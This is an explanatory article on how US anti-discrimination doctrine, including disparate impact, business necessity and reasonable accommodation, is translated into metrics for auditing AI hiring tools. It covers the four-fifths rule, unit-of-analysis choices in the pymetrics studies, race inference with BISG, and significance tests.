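# Turning discrimination law into tests for AI systems: disparate impact, business necessity and reasonable accommodation

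## The legal doctrines that an audit tries to measure

Discrimination law limits the grounds on which employers, lenders and landlords may choose between people. The main US employment discrimination statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers with fifteen or more employees from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Judges developed much of its doctrine in disputes over written tests and diploma requirements, decades before employers began to rank applicants with machine-learning models. Auditors who check these models for discrimination have adopted the vocabulary of those disputes and settled on a few numbers as proxies for the questions a judge would decide.

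Suppose a company hiring customer-service staff receives 1,000 applications, 400 from women and 600 from men. A model trained on the records of past employees scores each application, and the company interviews everyone who scores above a cut-off, which is 120 of the women (30%) and 300 of the men (50%). A woman the company turned away could bring either of two complaints, which require quite different evidence.

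### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A rejected job applicant might claim that a company turned her down because she is a woman. This is a claim of disparate treatment, which means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. Under *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, which the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces, she wins if she shows that sex was a motivating factor in the decision, even if other factors also played a part. The company cannot defend intentional discrimination by arguing that its business needed the practice.

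Disparate treatment can be as plain in software as in a manager's decisions. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) collects fifteen US enforcement actions over algorithms. In one, which ended in a settlement, the EEOC alleged that iTutor's recruiting software rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

The second complaint, disparate impact, does not depend on motive. The company may never have thought about sex, and the model may have no field for it, yet the cut-off removes women at a higher rate than men. If the company cannot justify the cut-off, it may have broken the law. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971.

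Duke Power's Dan River Steam Station, a generating plant in Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees. Fourteen were Black, and 13 of them brought the case. Chief Justice Burger's opinion began with how the plant had worked before Title VII. The company let Black employees into only one of its five departments, Labor, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four. In 1955 it began to require a high school diploma for a first assignment to any department except Labor. In 1965 it dropped the racial bar and began to require a diploma for transfers out of Labor as well. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees seeking jobs outside Labor.

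That September the company also began letting employees without a diploma qualify for transfer by passing two tests, the Wonderlic test of general intelligence and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. It set the passing scores near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

The old racial bar was the simplest form of disparate treatment. The new requirements did not mention race, and the lower courts found that Duke Power had adopted them without a discriminatory purpose. Some evidence supported that finding, since the company paid two thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. The Supreme Court left the finding in place but still ruled for the Black employees.

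The Court relied on evidence about the requirements' effect on Black workers and their relevance to the job. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate matter, the EEOC had found that 58% of white test-takers passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett, compared with 6% of Black test-takers. Duke Power had never seriously studied whether diplomas or test scores were related to job performance. A vice-president testified that the company thought the requirements would generally improve the workforce. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do satisfactory work and earn promotions in the departments that now required one.

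Burger wrote that "the touchstone is business necessity." Even with good intentions, an employer may not keep a practice that excludes Black workers unless it can show that the practice relates to job performance. Burger also wrote that Title VII does not entitle anyone to a job because they belong to a minority, a limit that later arguments tend to leave out. Employers may still use tests that measure the person for the job.

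### The three steps and their burdens of proof

Burger had placed the burden of justification on the employer. The Court changed that eighteen years later in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery-line workers were nonwhite and most workers in other jobs were white. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, recounts two holdings from the case. First, plaintiffs could not rest their case on a comparison of the two workforces and had to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. Second, an employer had only to produce evidence of a business justification, while the burden of persuading the court stayed with the plaintiffs. The legal scholar Selmi (2012) calls this second holding the "coup de grâce" in a run of decisions hostile to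 employment discrimination claims.

The difference between producing evidence and persuading a court decides close cases. Suppose the company with the screening model has one study in which the scores predict good service and another in which they do not, and a judge finds the two equally convincing. Under *Wards Cove* the company wins, because it has produced some evidence and the applicants have not overcome it, but it would lose if it carried the burden of persuasion.

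In the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, Congress put the burden of proving business necessity back on employers. It found that *Wards Cove* had weakened civil rights protections, and it said the Act was meant to codify the concepts of "business necessity" and "job related" as the Court had used them in *Griggs* and other cases before 1989. Congress kept the requirement that plaintiffs identify a specific practice. Title VII now sets out a disparate impact case in three steps, and it defines "demonstrates" as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion.

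The person who complains must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. In the example, she has to trace the low number of women interviewed to the model or its cut-off, rather than to, say, a job advertisement that reached mainly men. If she can show that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception matters a good deal for software, and might cover a score that recruiters adjust by hand without recording how. The company can end the case at this step, without having to justify the practice, by proving that the practice does not cause the disparity.

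At the second step, the burden passes to the employer, who must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The company would need evidence that applicants with higher scores do better at customer service. A vendor's assurance that the model finds talented people would resemble the Duke Power vice-president's testimony.

Even if the employer succeeds, the complaining party can still win by showing that an alternative practice would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt it. For example, a model might score applicants lower for gaps in employment, which are more common among women, even though a version without that feature predicts performance equally well. The company would be liable if it knew of that version and refused to switch. Title VII takes its concept of an alternative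 practice from the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*.

Even a large disparity is therefore only the first step in a discrimination case. If the model's score counts as an employment-related test, the company also cannot lawfully use the quickest fix, a lower cut-off for women, because Title VII prohibits different cut-off scores on such tests by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

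### Reasonable accommodation

The two doctrines above rest on comparisons, either between how an employer treated one person and how it would have treated someone else, or between groups. Reasonable accommodation is a duty toward a single person, and it requires the employer to treat that person differently from the rest. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 creates this duty for disability, and Title VII contains a parallel duty for religious observance. The employer must make the change unless it proves that doing so would cause undue hardship to the business. Congress has since extended the idea through the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, in force since 2023. *The Big Ten*, by the employment law firm Constangy, describes the Act as requiring employers to go beyond non-discrimination and accommodate pregnancy and related conditions.

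Suppose the company's model uses results from a timed exercise in which applicants answer customers' messages. A blind applicant who uses a screen reader can do the exercise well but needs more time. She can claim that the company should change the time limit for her without arguing that it is bad for applicants in general, and the company can keep it for everyone else. Statistics about other blind applicants do not settle her claim either way. Even if applicants with and without disabilities passed at the same rate, the company might owe her the extra time.

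Disparate impact and reasonable accommodation law overlap in places. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) notes that when a practice burdens people with disabilities as a group, an employer's defence may include showing that no reasonable accommodation would remove the disparity.

### Legal standards and metrics

"Job related", "business necessity" and "undue hardship" are legal standards. A judge applies each to the facts of one dispute, hears both sides on which facts count, and gives reasons. A metric is a calculation that gives the same result to anyone who runs it on the same data, and it reflects the circumstances of a case only to the extent that someone has already turned them into data.

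The phrase "disparate impact" now refers to both, which causes much of the confusion in this field. Watkins and Chen separate four uses of it: the body of law, a finding by a court or regulator that someone has violated that law, the chain of reasoning that leads to the finding, and a metric that computer scientists named after the other three. For the metric they quote a definition by Feldman and colleagues, under which a data set "has disparate impact" if

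Pr(selected | minority group) / Pr(selected | majority group) ≤ 0.8.

The left-hand side is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The threshold comes from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978 to decide which employers to examine more closely. For the company's applicants the ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, which is enough to establish disparate impact under this definition. In court, it would be only part of the applicants' evidence for the first step.

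Auditors have a usual stand-in for each of the later steps too.

| Legal question | Who must prove it | Number commonly used in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Does a particular practice cause a disparity? | The person who complains | Impact ratio |
| Is the practice job related and consistent with business necessity? | The employer | Predictive accuracy |
| Is there an alternative with a smaller disparity that the employer refuses to adopt? | The person who complains | Trade-off curve between accuracy and disparity |
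| Does this person need a change, and would it cause undue hardship? | The person shows the need, the employer the hardship | No settled number |

Predictive accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's prediction matches a recorded outcome, such as whether a supervisor later rated the employee as good. It bears on job-relatedness only to the extent that the recorded outcome reflects job performance, since a model could predict biased ratings very accurately. The trade-off curve plots the accuracy and disparity of many versions of a model, so an auditor can see whether any version reduces the disparity with little or no loss of accuracy. This helps at the third step, but the curve doesn't show whether the employer knew of the better version or refused it.

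These substitutions help auditors considerably. The Dan River employees filed their charges with the EEOC in early 1966, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1971. A company could calculate a new model's impact ratio in an afternoon, using last year's applications, before the model has rejected anyone, and repeat it after every update. Courts have also given employers little guidance on models. Several of the actions that Chien and colleagues collected ended in settlements, including those against the tenant-screening firm SafeRent and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, and a case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, was still pending in May 2025. A settlement can change what a company does, but it doesn't produce a ruling on whether the model was justified.

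A metric first loses some of the evidence that a judge can take into account. Both pairs of percentages in *Griggs* described people other than applicants at Dan River. One covered the men of North Carolina and the other came from a different EEOC matter, and the Court connected them to the plant through the state's history of segregated schooling. With 14 Black employees at the plant, a selection rate from its own records would have been very unreliable. The metric needs a table of applicants and outcomes, and somebody must choose who belongs in it, a choice that can't be seen in the resulting ratio. Watkins and Chen give the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn, who could be compared with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Courts have settled such disputes differently depending on the facts and the purpose of the statute.

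A second problem is that people stop after the first step. Fairness toolkits, the software packages that calculate such metrics, popularised the ratio under the name "disparate impact", which is the name of the whole doctrine. A user may well conclude that a ratio of 0.6 means a violation and 0.85 means compliance. But the company may be able to justify the 0.6, and 0.85 in a large applicant pool can still support a claim, because courts usually give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the ratio. Even careful writers confuse the ratio with the doctrine. Chien and colleagues, who warn against this habit, state that the Supreme Court endorsed the four-fifths rule in *Griggs*. The Court could not have done so, because it decided *Griggs* in 1971 and the earliest version of the rule that Watkins and Chen could trace is Californian guidance from 1972.

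Watkins and Chen's conclusion that the ratio is largely irrelevant to a legal finding seems too strong. The significance tests that courts prefer start from the same counts of applicants and people who passed, and an employer that finds a ratio of 0.6 before launch has learned something its lawyers would want to know. Their objection is much more convincing against using the ratio as a verdict.

Standards can also become stricter or laxer while their wording stays the same. A fixed threshold gives employers something to plan around, but it does not follow these changes. *Defining the Business Necessity Defense to the Disparate Impact Cause of Action* describes how the cases after *Griggs* at first placed a heavy burden on employers and later cases moved away from it. The standard is still changing. Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity", and in June 2026 the Office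 of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that a practice need only rationally serve a valid business purpose. That reading is far more lenient than the older cases, and others contest it. The EEOC has also sent its plan to rescind the 1978 guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, to the White House for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. An auditor who reports that the company's model is 70% accurate would therefore have to state under which reading of the defence 70% is enough.

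## Choosing the decision, the applicant pool and the groups

The impact ratio of 0.6 for the company hiring customer-service staff was calculated with the interview as the decision, the 1,000 people who applied as the pool, and women and men as the groups. Another auditor could reasonably choose differently on each point and get a different ratio from the same company. In a recent study of 4 million job applications, one such choice, whether to analyze all jobs together or each job separately, determined whether a screening tool appeared to have any adverse impact on Black applicants.

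### The decision and its stage

The person who complains has to identify a particular practice, and most hiring processes contain several. The company's model scores an application, the cut-off determines who gets an interview, and a manager then chooses whom to hire. An auditor could calculate a ratio for each step or one for the whole process.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a Connecticut welfare agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep the position they had to pass a written test, and all four failed. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of the 259 white candidates (80%), so the Black pass rate was 0.68 times the white rate. The four sued. About a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of the candidates who had passed, using what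 an appeals court described as an affirmative action program. This meant that 11 of the 48 Black candidates (23%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (14%) were promoted. The state argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense.

The Court rejected the argument five to four. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII chiefly protects the individual employee, so an employer cannot make up for excluding one Black candidate by promoting another. Connecticut still had to show that the test measured skills a supervisor needs. Justice Powell dissented, and Burger, who had written *Griggs*, joined him. Powell complained that the four employees had proved their case with group figures from the middle of the process but would not let the state answer with group figures from the end. He also feared that state and local governments that could not afford validated tests would turn to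 quotas.

Powell had a point about consistency, since nobody can prove disparate impact without group figures. But an auditor who applied the four-fifths rule only to the final promotions would have missed the test that eliminated Teal. The auditor would instead have found adverse impact on the white candidates, whose promotion rate was 0.59 of the Black rate.

An auditor needs a ratio for each stage and one for the whole process. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate, every stage meets the four-fifths rule, but women pass the whole process at 73% of the men's rate, which does not. A good final ratio is still no defense to a disparity at one stage. The enforcement agencies explained in 1979 that they used final results to decide when to start enforcement action, and that the bottom-line concept was "not a rule of law".

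*Teal* was about a test that candidates had to pass. Software often gives a recommendation that a recruiter may ignore, so the auditor has to find out what recruiters did with it. The vendor pymetrics, for example, scores applicants on how they play online games. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* how the company sorted applicants into three tiers, typically divided at the 50th and 70th percentiles, though each client could move the thresholds. An employer that interviews the top two tiers and one that interviews only the top tier use the same scores to make different decisions, and one decision may have adverse impact even if the other does not.

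Some decisions also depend partly on the results of earlier ones. Chien and colleagues recount that in the case against the tenant-screening firm SafeRent, rental applicants objected that its score drew on credit scores, which tend to be lower for Black and Hispanic people. A ratio computed from SafeRent's scores would include that disparity, but a reader couldn't tell from the ratio that it came from credit scores.

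### Who counts as an applicant

Suppose the company's 1,000 applications leave out 100 women and 20 men who started the timed exercise and gave up. If the auditor counts them, the interview rate is 24% for women (120 of 500) and 48% for men (300 of 620), and the ratio falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Counting them makes sense if the exercise drove them away, because the exercise is part of the selection process, but it makes less sense if they gave up because they had found other jobs.

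Vendors often decide who counts as an applicant while cleaning their data. When pymetrics builds and tests a model, it drops by default anyone who skipped more than two of its games. An auditor who receives only the cleaned data cannot check whether members of one group skipped games more often.

Auditors may also test a tool on people who never applied for the job. Before releasing a model, pymetrics runs it on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players of its games who reported their race or sex, with equal numbers from each group. In the summer of 2020, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues at Northeastern University examined this procedure, using the code behind seven completed models and the full data for one of them. The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly, and the auditors could not get a biased model past it with manipulated training data. Their report to the company,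 *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, states that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to limits on its scope.

Pymetrics and the auditors agreed the scope of the audit in advance, and it left out the checks that the company runs each year on models already in use. The company paid for the audit through a grant to the university, which it handed over before seeing any findings. This arrangement protected the auditors' independence reasonably well, but the audit tested whether models passed on a balanced group of past players, and the people who apply for a job at a bank or a warehouse can differ from that group. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) said it rechecks models after release for this reason, because the applicant pool "can highly impact" the results.

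### One job or many

A vendor that screens for many employers, or an employer with many jobs, can combine all its decisions into one ratio. The table below shows this for two positions.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position X | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Position Y | 240 of 300 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 290 of 400 (72.5%) | 0.93 |

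Position X has a large disparity and Position Y has none. Because three quarters of the applications are for Position Y, the pooled ratio passes comfortably. But the lack of disparity at Position Y does not help a Black applicant to Position X.

Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose one position selects 20% of every group and another selects 80% of every group. If 300 Black and 100 white applicants apply for the more selective position, and 100 Black and 300 white applicants apply for the other, the pooled selection rates are 35% for Black applicants and 65% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.54. Pooling can therefore bias an audit against the employer as well as in its favor.

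*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found the first kind of error on a large scale. The researchers obtained records from pymetrics of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not block publication.

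The researchers knew whether the model had recommended the applicant for each application, and it did so in about 58% of cases. They treated a missing recommendation as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, probably too many for recruiters to read. This assumption is plausible for most of these jobs, but the researchers also cite work in which recruiters with fewer applications shortlisted 18% to 31% of the applicants ranked in the bottom half.

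They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group only if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance, so they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions tested | With adverse impact | After correction | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions (after correction) |
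|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

When all positions are pooled, every group passes. The ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90. When positions are considered separately, about one in ten of those tested had adverse impact on Black applicants even after the correction, and those positions drew a quarter of all Black applications. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320. The numbers for white applicants are small, so chance alone probably does not explain the pattern.

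Because some people applied more than once, the share of people affected differs from the share of applications affected. Among Black applicants, 30.7% were affected. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, incorrectly gives this figure as 26%, which is the share of applications.

Pooling by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact in individual positions. Across computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but 15 of the 48 positions had adverse impact, or 8 after correction.

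Bommasani and colleagues argue that the position is the right unit because the Uniform Guidelines judge selection job by job and aim to identify discrimination by a single employer. They compare pooling positions to approving a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses because the overall totals for men and women are even. The way pymetrics builds its models supports their argument. The company trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of a client's current employees in a role from other players, so the client's choice of employees shapes the result. Some positions share a model, but an auditor has no single test to judge across all 1,746 positions.

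This explains how pymetrics's own researchers, who published only aggregate figures, could earlier report no gap that would prompt scrutiny. It also suggests that the Northeastern audit, besides using past players, covered too few positions to settle the matter. If 10.6% of positions have adverse impact on Black applicants, a random sample of seven positions will include none of them about 46% of the time.

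The correction for multiple tests suits a study of a whole vendor better than a claim against one employer. An applicant rejected for one job has little reason to care how many other jobs the researchers tested, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the EEOC might investigate positions from the uncorrected list. But an auditor can also divide the data too finely, splitting one job by month, office and recruiter until every group is too small to test. Fixing the unit of analysis before looking at the results guards against employers pooling data to pass and critics splitting it to find a failure.

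The study also covers only one vendor, whose games may give different results from résumé screening. It cannot show that any employer broke the law, because the researchers had no evidence on whether the scores predict job performance or whether a better alternative existed. They also applied a US standard to a worldwide pool. Only 16% of applicants listed the United States as their country, 54% listed no country, and the most common city was London, so Title VII probably does not cover some of these positions.

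Even a separate ratio for each position misses the harm to people whom the same vendor rejects everywhere they apply. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% received none. Both figures are higher than the researchers would expect if the decisions for each position were independent. The vendor, pymetrics, reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so similar models tend to reject the same person again.

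The researchers compared their results with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, the rejections did look independent. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the economists had made their applications equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and weaker ones would be rejected more often under almost any method. Discrimination law also gives these applicants no claim unless the rejections follow a protected trait.

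### Which groups to compare

The pymetrics procedure that Northeastern audited compared seven groups: men, women, and five racial or ethnic categories that the EEOC uses. It did not compare groups by religion, national origin, age or disability, so a tool could pass every comparison and still have adverse impact on older applicants. Applicants outside the United States may also not recognize themselves in the categories.

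Separate comparisons by race and by sex can miss a disparity that affects a combination of the two, such as Black women. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and an employer selects 60 white women, 40 white men, 40 Black women and 60 Black men. The selection rate is 50% for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants, so the ratios by race and by sex are both 1.0. But the employer selected Black women at two thirds the rate of white women. The Northeastern auditors agreed with pymetrics not to test such intersections, on the grounds that the EEOC did not treat them as protected groups.

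In the data that Bommasani and colleagues studied, combining race and sex sharply raised the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions with adverse impact on their own group. The share was 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole, 43.8% for Black women and 35.4% for Black men. Part of the increase probably comes from the comparison itself, since the highest selection rate among many small groups is usually above the highest among a few large ones. White applicants' ratio across positions also fell when the researchers split the groups, from 0.96 to 0.91 for women and 0.92 for men. An auditor can separate this effect from differences in the subgroups' own selection rates by keeping the same comparison group before and after the split.

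### When group membership is unknown

All of these comparisons require knowing each applicant's group. The usual method is to ask, but many applicants don't answer or are never asked. In 2020 pymetrics told the Northeastern auditors that more than 75% of players completed its optional survey. In the larger data set, race was missing for 60% of applicants. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, which may explain much of the difference.

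Bommasani and colleagues expect that missing race data made their totals too low, because applicants with no recorded race were not counted and the researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported theirs. That reasoning holds for the number of people and positions affected, but the ratio at any one position could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race fared differently from those who didn't.

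When few answers are missing, an auditor can calculate how much they could change the result. In *Teal*, 15 of the 329 candidates did not identify their race, and 9 of them passed. If those nine were all Black and the six who failed were all white, the ratio of Black to white pass rates would rise from 0.68 to 0.79. If the nine were all white and the six all Black, it would fall to 0.60. The ratio would therefore stay below 0.8 however the 15 were divided between the two groups. If 60% of answers were missing, the same calculation would allow almost any result.

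The alternative is to infer race from other records. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) combines census data on surnames with census data on where people live:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

The auditor multiplies the two probabilities on the right for each racial group, then scales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and Black people are three times as likely as white people to live in her area. BISG gives her a 75% probability of being Black. The formula assumes that surname and place of residence are independent within each racial group, which is only roughly true.

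Chien and colleagues describe cases that show why investigators use such estimates. The insurer Allstate kept no record of its policyholders' race, so when it settled a case over allegedly discriminatory premiums in 2007, nobody could identify the customers to notify. The Justice Department and Meta agreed, in their settlement over housing advertisements, to measure disparities with BISG. But BISG requires names and addresses, and the pymetrics data contained no names.

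Errors in these estimates distort the ratio. Position X in the table above has a true ratio of 0.60. If the method assigns 20% of each group to the other at random, the group it labels Black contains 80 Black and 20 white applicants. The employer selected 24 of those Black applicants and 10 of those white applicants, a rate of 34%. The group labeled white has a rate of 46%, so the ratio rises to 0.74. With 30% of each group mislabeled, the ratio rises to 0.82, high enough for a large disparity to pass the four-fifths rule.

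In practice, errors are not random, which makes their effect harder to predict. BISG tends to misclassify Black people who live in mostly white areas. If employers select those applicants more often than other Black applicants, counting them as white can make the gap in selection rates look larger than it is. An auditor can test the method on applicants who reported their race, although those applicants may not resemble the ones who didn't.

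Better records would help more than better estimates, but employers and vendors have reasons to avoid keeping them. Bommasani and colleagues worry that findings like theirs will discourage companies from collecting or sharing demographic data. Federal policy is also moving toward less data collection. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) describes a 2–1 EEOC vote in July 2026 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex. Those reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates, but they help investigators decide where to look.

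Employers may still have to collect such data under some state laws and the Uniform Guidelines, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*. But the EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to them from its hiring regulations after the Justice Department called the Guidelines unlawful.

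## Computing the disparity: the four-fifths ratio and significance tests

After choosing a decision, a pool and two groups to compare, an auditor computes the disparity from four counts: the number of applicants in each group and the number the employer selected from each. The impact ratio measures the size of the gap between the groups, and a significance test measures how easily chance could have produced it. The two measures often lead to different conclusions, and the 1978 text that made the ratio famous allowed for that.

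### The rule and its exceptions

California's Fair Employment Practice Commission issued the earliest known version of the four-fifths rule in 1972. No official document explains the number, but Watkins and Chen relay an account from the meeting where the drafters chose it. The drafters wanted a statistical test as the first step, but the consultants who would enforce the guidelines had no practical way to run one. Some drafters wanted a threshold of 70% and others wanted 90%, so they settled on 80%. Under their scheme, an employer that met the ratio would not face a significance test.

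Federal agencies had a similar problem. Eleanor Holmes Norton, then chair of the EEOC, said in a 1978 interview that the agency had to triage an estimated 80,000 investigations a year. That August the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice included the four-fifths ratio in the Uniform Guidelines. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that employers cared so much about the ratio because they did not have to validate a test that had no adverse impact, and validation was complicated and expensive.

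Under the four-fifths rule in the EEOC (2024) regulations, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate "which is less than four-fifths (4/5) (or eighty percent)" of the highest group's rate "as evidence of adverse impact", and generally do not treat a higher rate that way. The same paragraph makes exceptions to both parts of the rule.

A smaller gap can still be adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not be adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and lacks statistical significance, or if a special recruiting program brought in unusual applicants from that group. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at what happened when others used the same procedure in similar circumstances. If an employer keeps no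 records and employs fewer members of a group than the labor market would suggest, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

In 1979 the agencies worked through an example, which Watkins and Chen reprint. An employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Only the last indicates adverse impact, because a ratio of exactly 0.80 is not below four-fifths.

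### Testing whether chance explains the gap

Call the higher selection rate p₁ and the lower one p₂, with n₁ and n₂ applicants in the two groups, and let p be the selection rate for both groups together. The impact ratio and the usual test for two proportions are then

impact ratio = p₂ / p₁

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ].

The denominator of z is the standard error, roughly the gap that chance would typically produce if the employer selected from both groups at the same underlying rate. A z of 2 means the actual gap is twice that size. Statisticians convert z into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the underlying rates were equal. By convention, they call a result significant when the p-value is below 5%, which corresponds to a z above 1.96. The chi-squared test, which experts often use in court, is the same calculation with z squared.

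The company hiring customer-service staff has a ratio of 0.6 and a z-score of 6.3. Both measures indicate a disparity that the company needs to explain. They are harder to reconcile in the three cases below.

| Group selected more often | Group selected less often | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 (50%) | 38 of 100 (38%) | 0.76 | 1.97 | 0.57 to 1.01 |
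| 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,500 of 10,000 (45%) | 0.90 | 7.1 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| 10 of 20 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.21 to 1.70 |

The interval in the last column is the range of underlying ratios reasonably compatible with the counts. It uses an approximate standard error for the ratio's logarithm, √[(1 − p₁)/x₁ + (1 − p₂)/x₂], where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers selected.

The employer in the first row fails the four-fifths rule, and the disparity is only just significant, with a p-value of 4.9%. If it had selected one more person from the smaller group, the ratio would be 0.78 and z would fall to 1.80, which is not significant. A claim shouldn't depend on one person in 300, so the evidence in this row is borderline.

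The second employer passes the rule comfortably, although chance is not a plausible explanation for its gap. At equal rates, it would have selected 500 more people from the second group. The Guidelines' exception for smaller differences covers this case if the agencies consider 500 people a practical difference.

The third employer has the lowest ratio but the weakest evidence of a disparity. One more selection from the smaller group would raise its ratio to exactly 0.80, which passes the four-fifths test.

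The third row also needs a different test. The z-test uses a bell curve to approximate the variation expected by chance, and the approximation is poor when the counts are small. A common rule of thumb is to work out how many people in each group the employer would have selected and rejected at equal rates, and to use an exact test if any of these four numbers is below five. Here the employer selected 13 of 30 people, so at equal rates it would have selected about 4.3 from the group of ten, which is below the threshold.

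Fisher's exact test calculates probabilities as if the 13 places were assigned at random among the 30 applicants. The smaller group would receive three or fewer places in 26% of random assignments. The two-sided p-value, which counts every result no more likely than the actual one, is 44%, compared with 30% from the z-test. Neither is close to significant, so both tests lead to the same conclusion.

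The choice of test does make a difference in the first row, where Fisher's test gives 5.1%, just above the 5% threshold, and the z-test gives a value below it. Watkins and Chen cite *Stevenson v. City and County of San Francisco* (2016), in which one expert used Fisher's test and found no significant disparity, while the other used chi-squared and found one. An auditor can avoid appearing to choose the test for its result by naming it before looking at the data.

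The ratio produces many false alarms in small applicant pools. Suppose an employer selects men and women with the same probability of 30%. With ten applicants of each sex, the four-fifths rule will show adverse impact on one sex or the other about 76% of the time. This false alarm rate is still about 30% with 100 applicants of each sex, and falls to about 0.1% with 1,000 of each.

Significance tests have the opposite weakness in small pools, where they miss real disparities. If the third employer had the same result in four hiring rounds, it would select 40 of 80 people from one group and 12 of 40 from the other in total. The ratio would still be 0.60, but z would be 2.1. An auditor who tested each round separately would never find a significant difference, which is a good reason to use the longer period that the Guidelines allow.

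In very large pools, almost any gap is statistically significant. With 20,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49% give a z of 2.0. Raghavan and Kim warn that a significant result can reflect the size of the data set as much as discriminatory behavior.

### The courts' two or three standard deviations

Judges usually discuss significance in standard deviations, a practice that dates to a footnote in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977). Rodrigo Partida, who had been convicted in Texas, argued that Hidalgo County discriminated against Mexican Americans in selecting grand jurors. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population. The county summoned 870 people for grand jury service over eleven years. A random draw should have included about 688 Mexican Americans, but the county summoned only 339.

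The U.S. Supreme Court calculated the standard deviation of such a draw as √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12, which put the county about 29 standard deviations below the expected number. As a general rule for large samples, it wrote, a difference "greater than two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random. The Court did not need to choose between two and three because the shortfall was 29. Two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of 4.6% and three to 0.27%, so the phrase covers different standards of evidence. The disparity for the first employer in the table, at 1.97 standard deviations, would be significant at the 5% level but still fall short of two.

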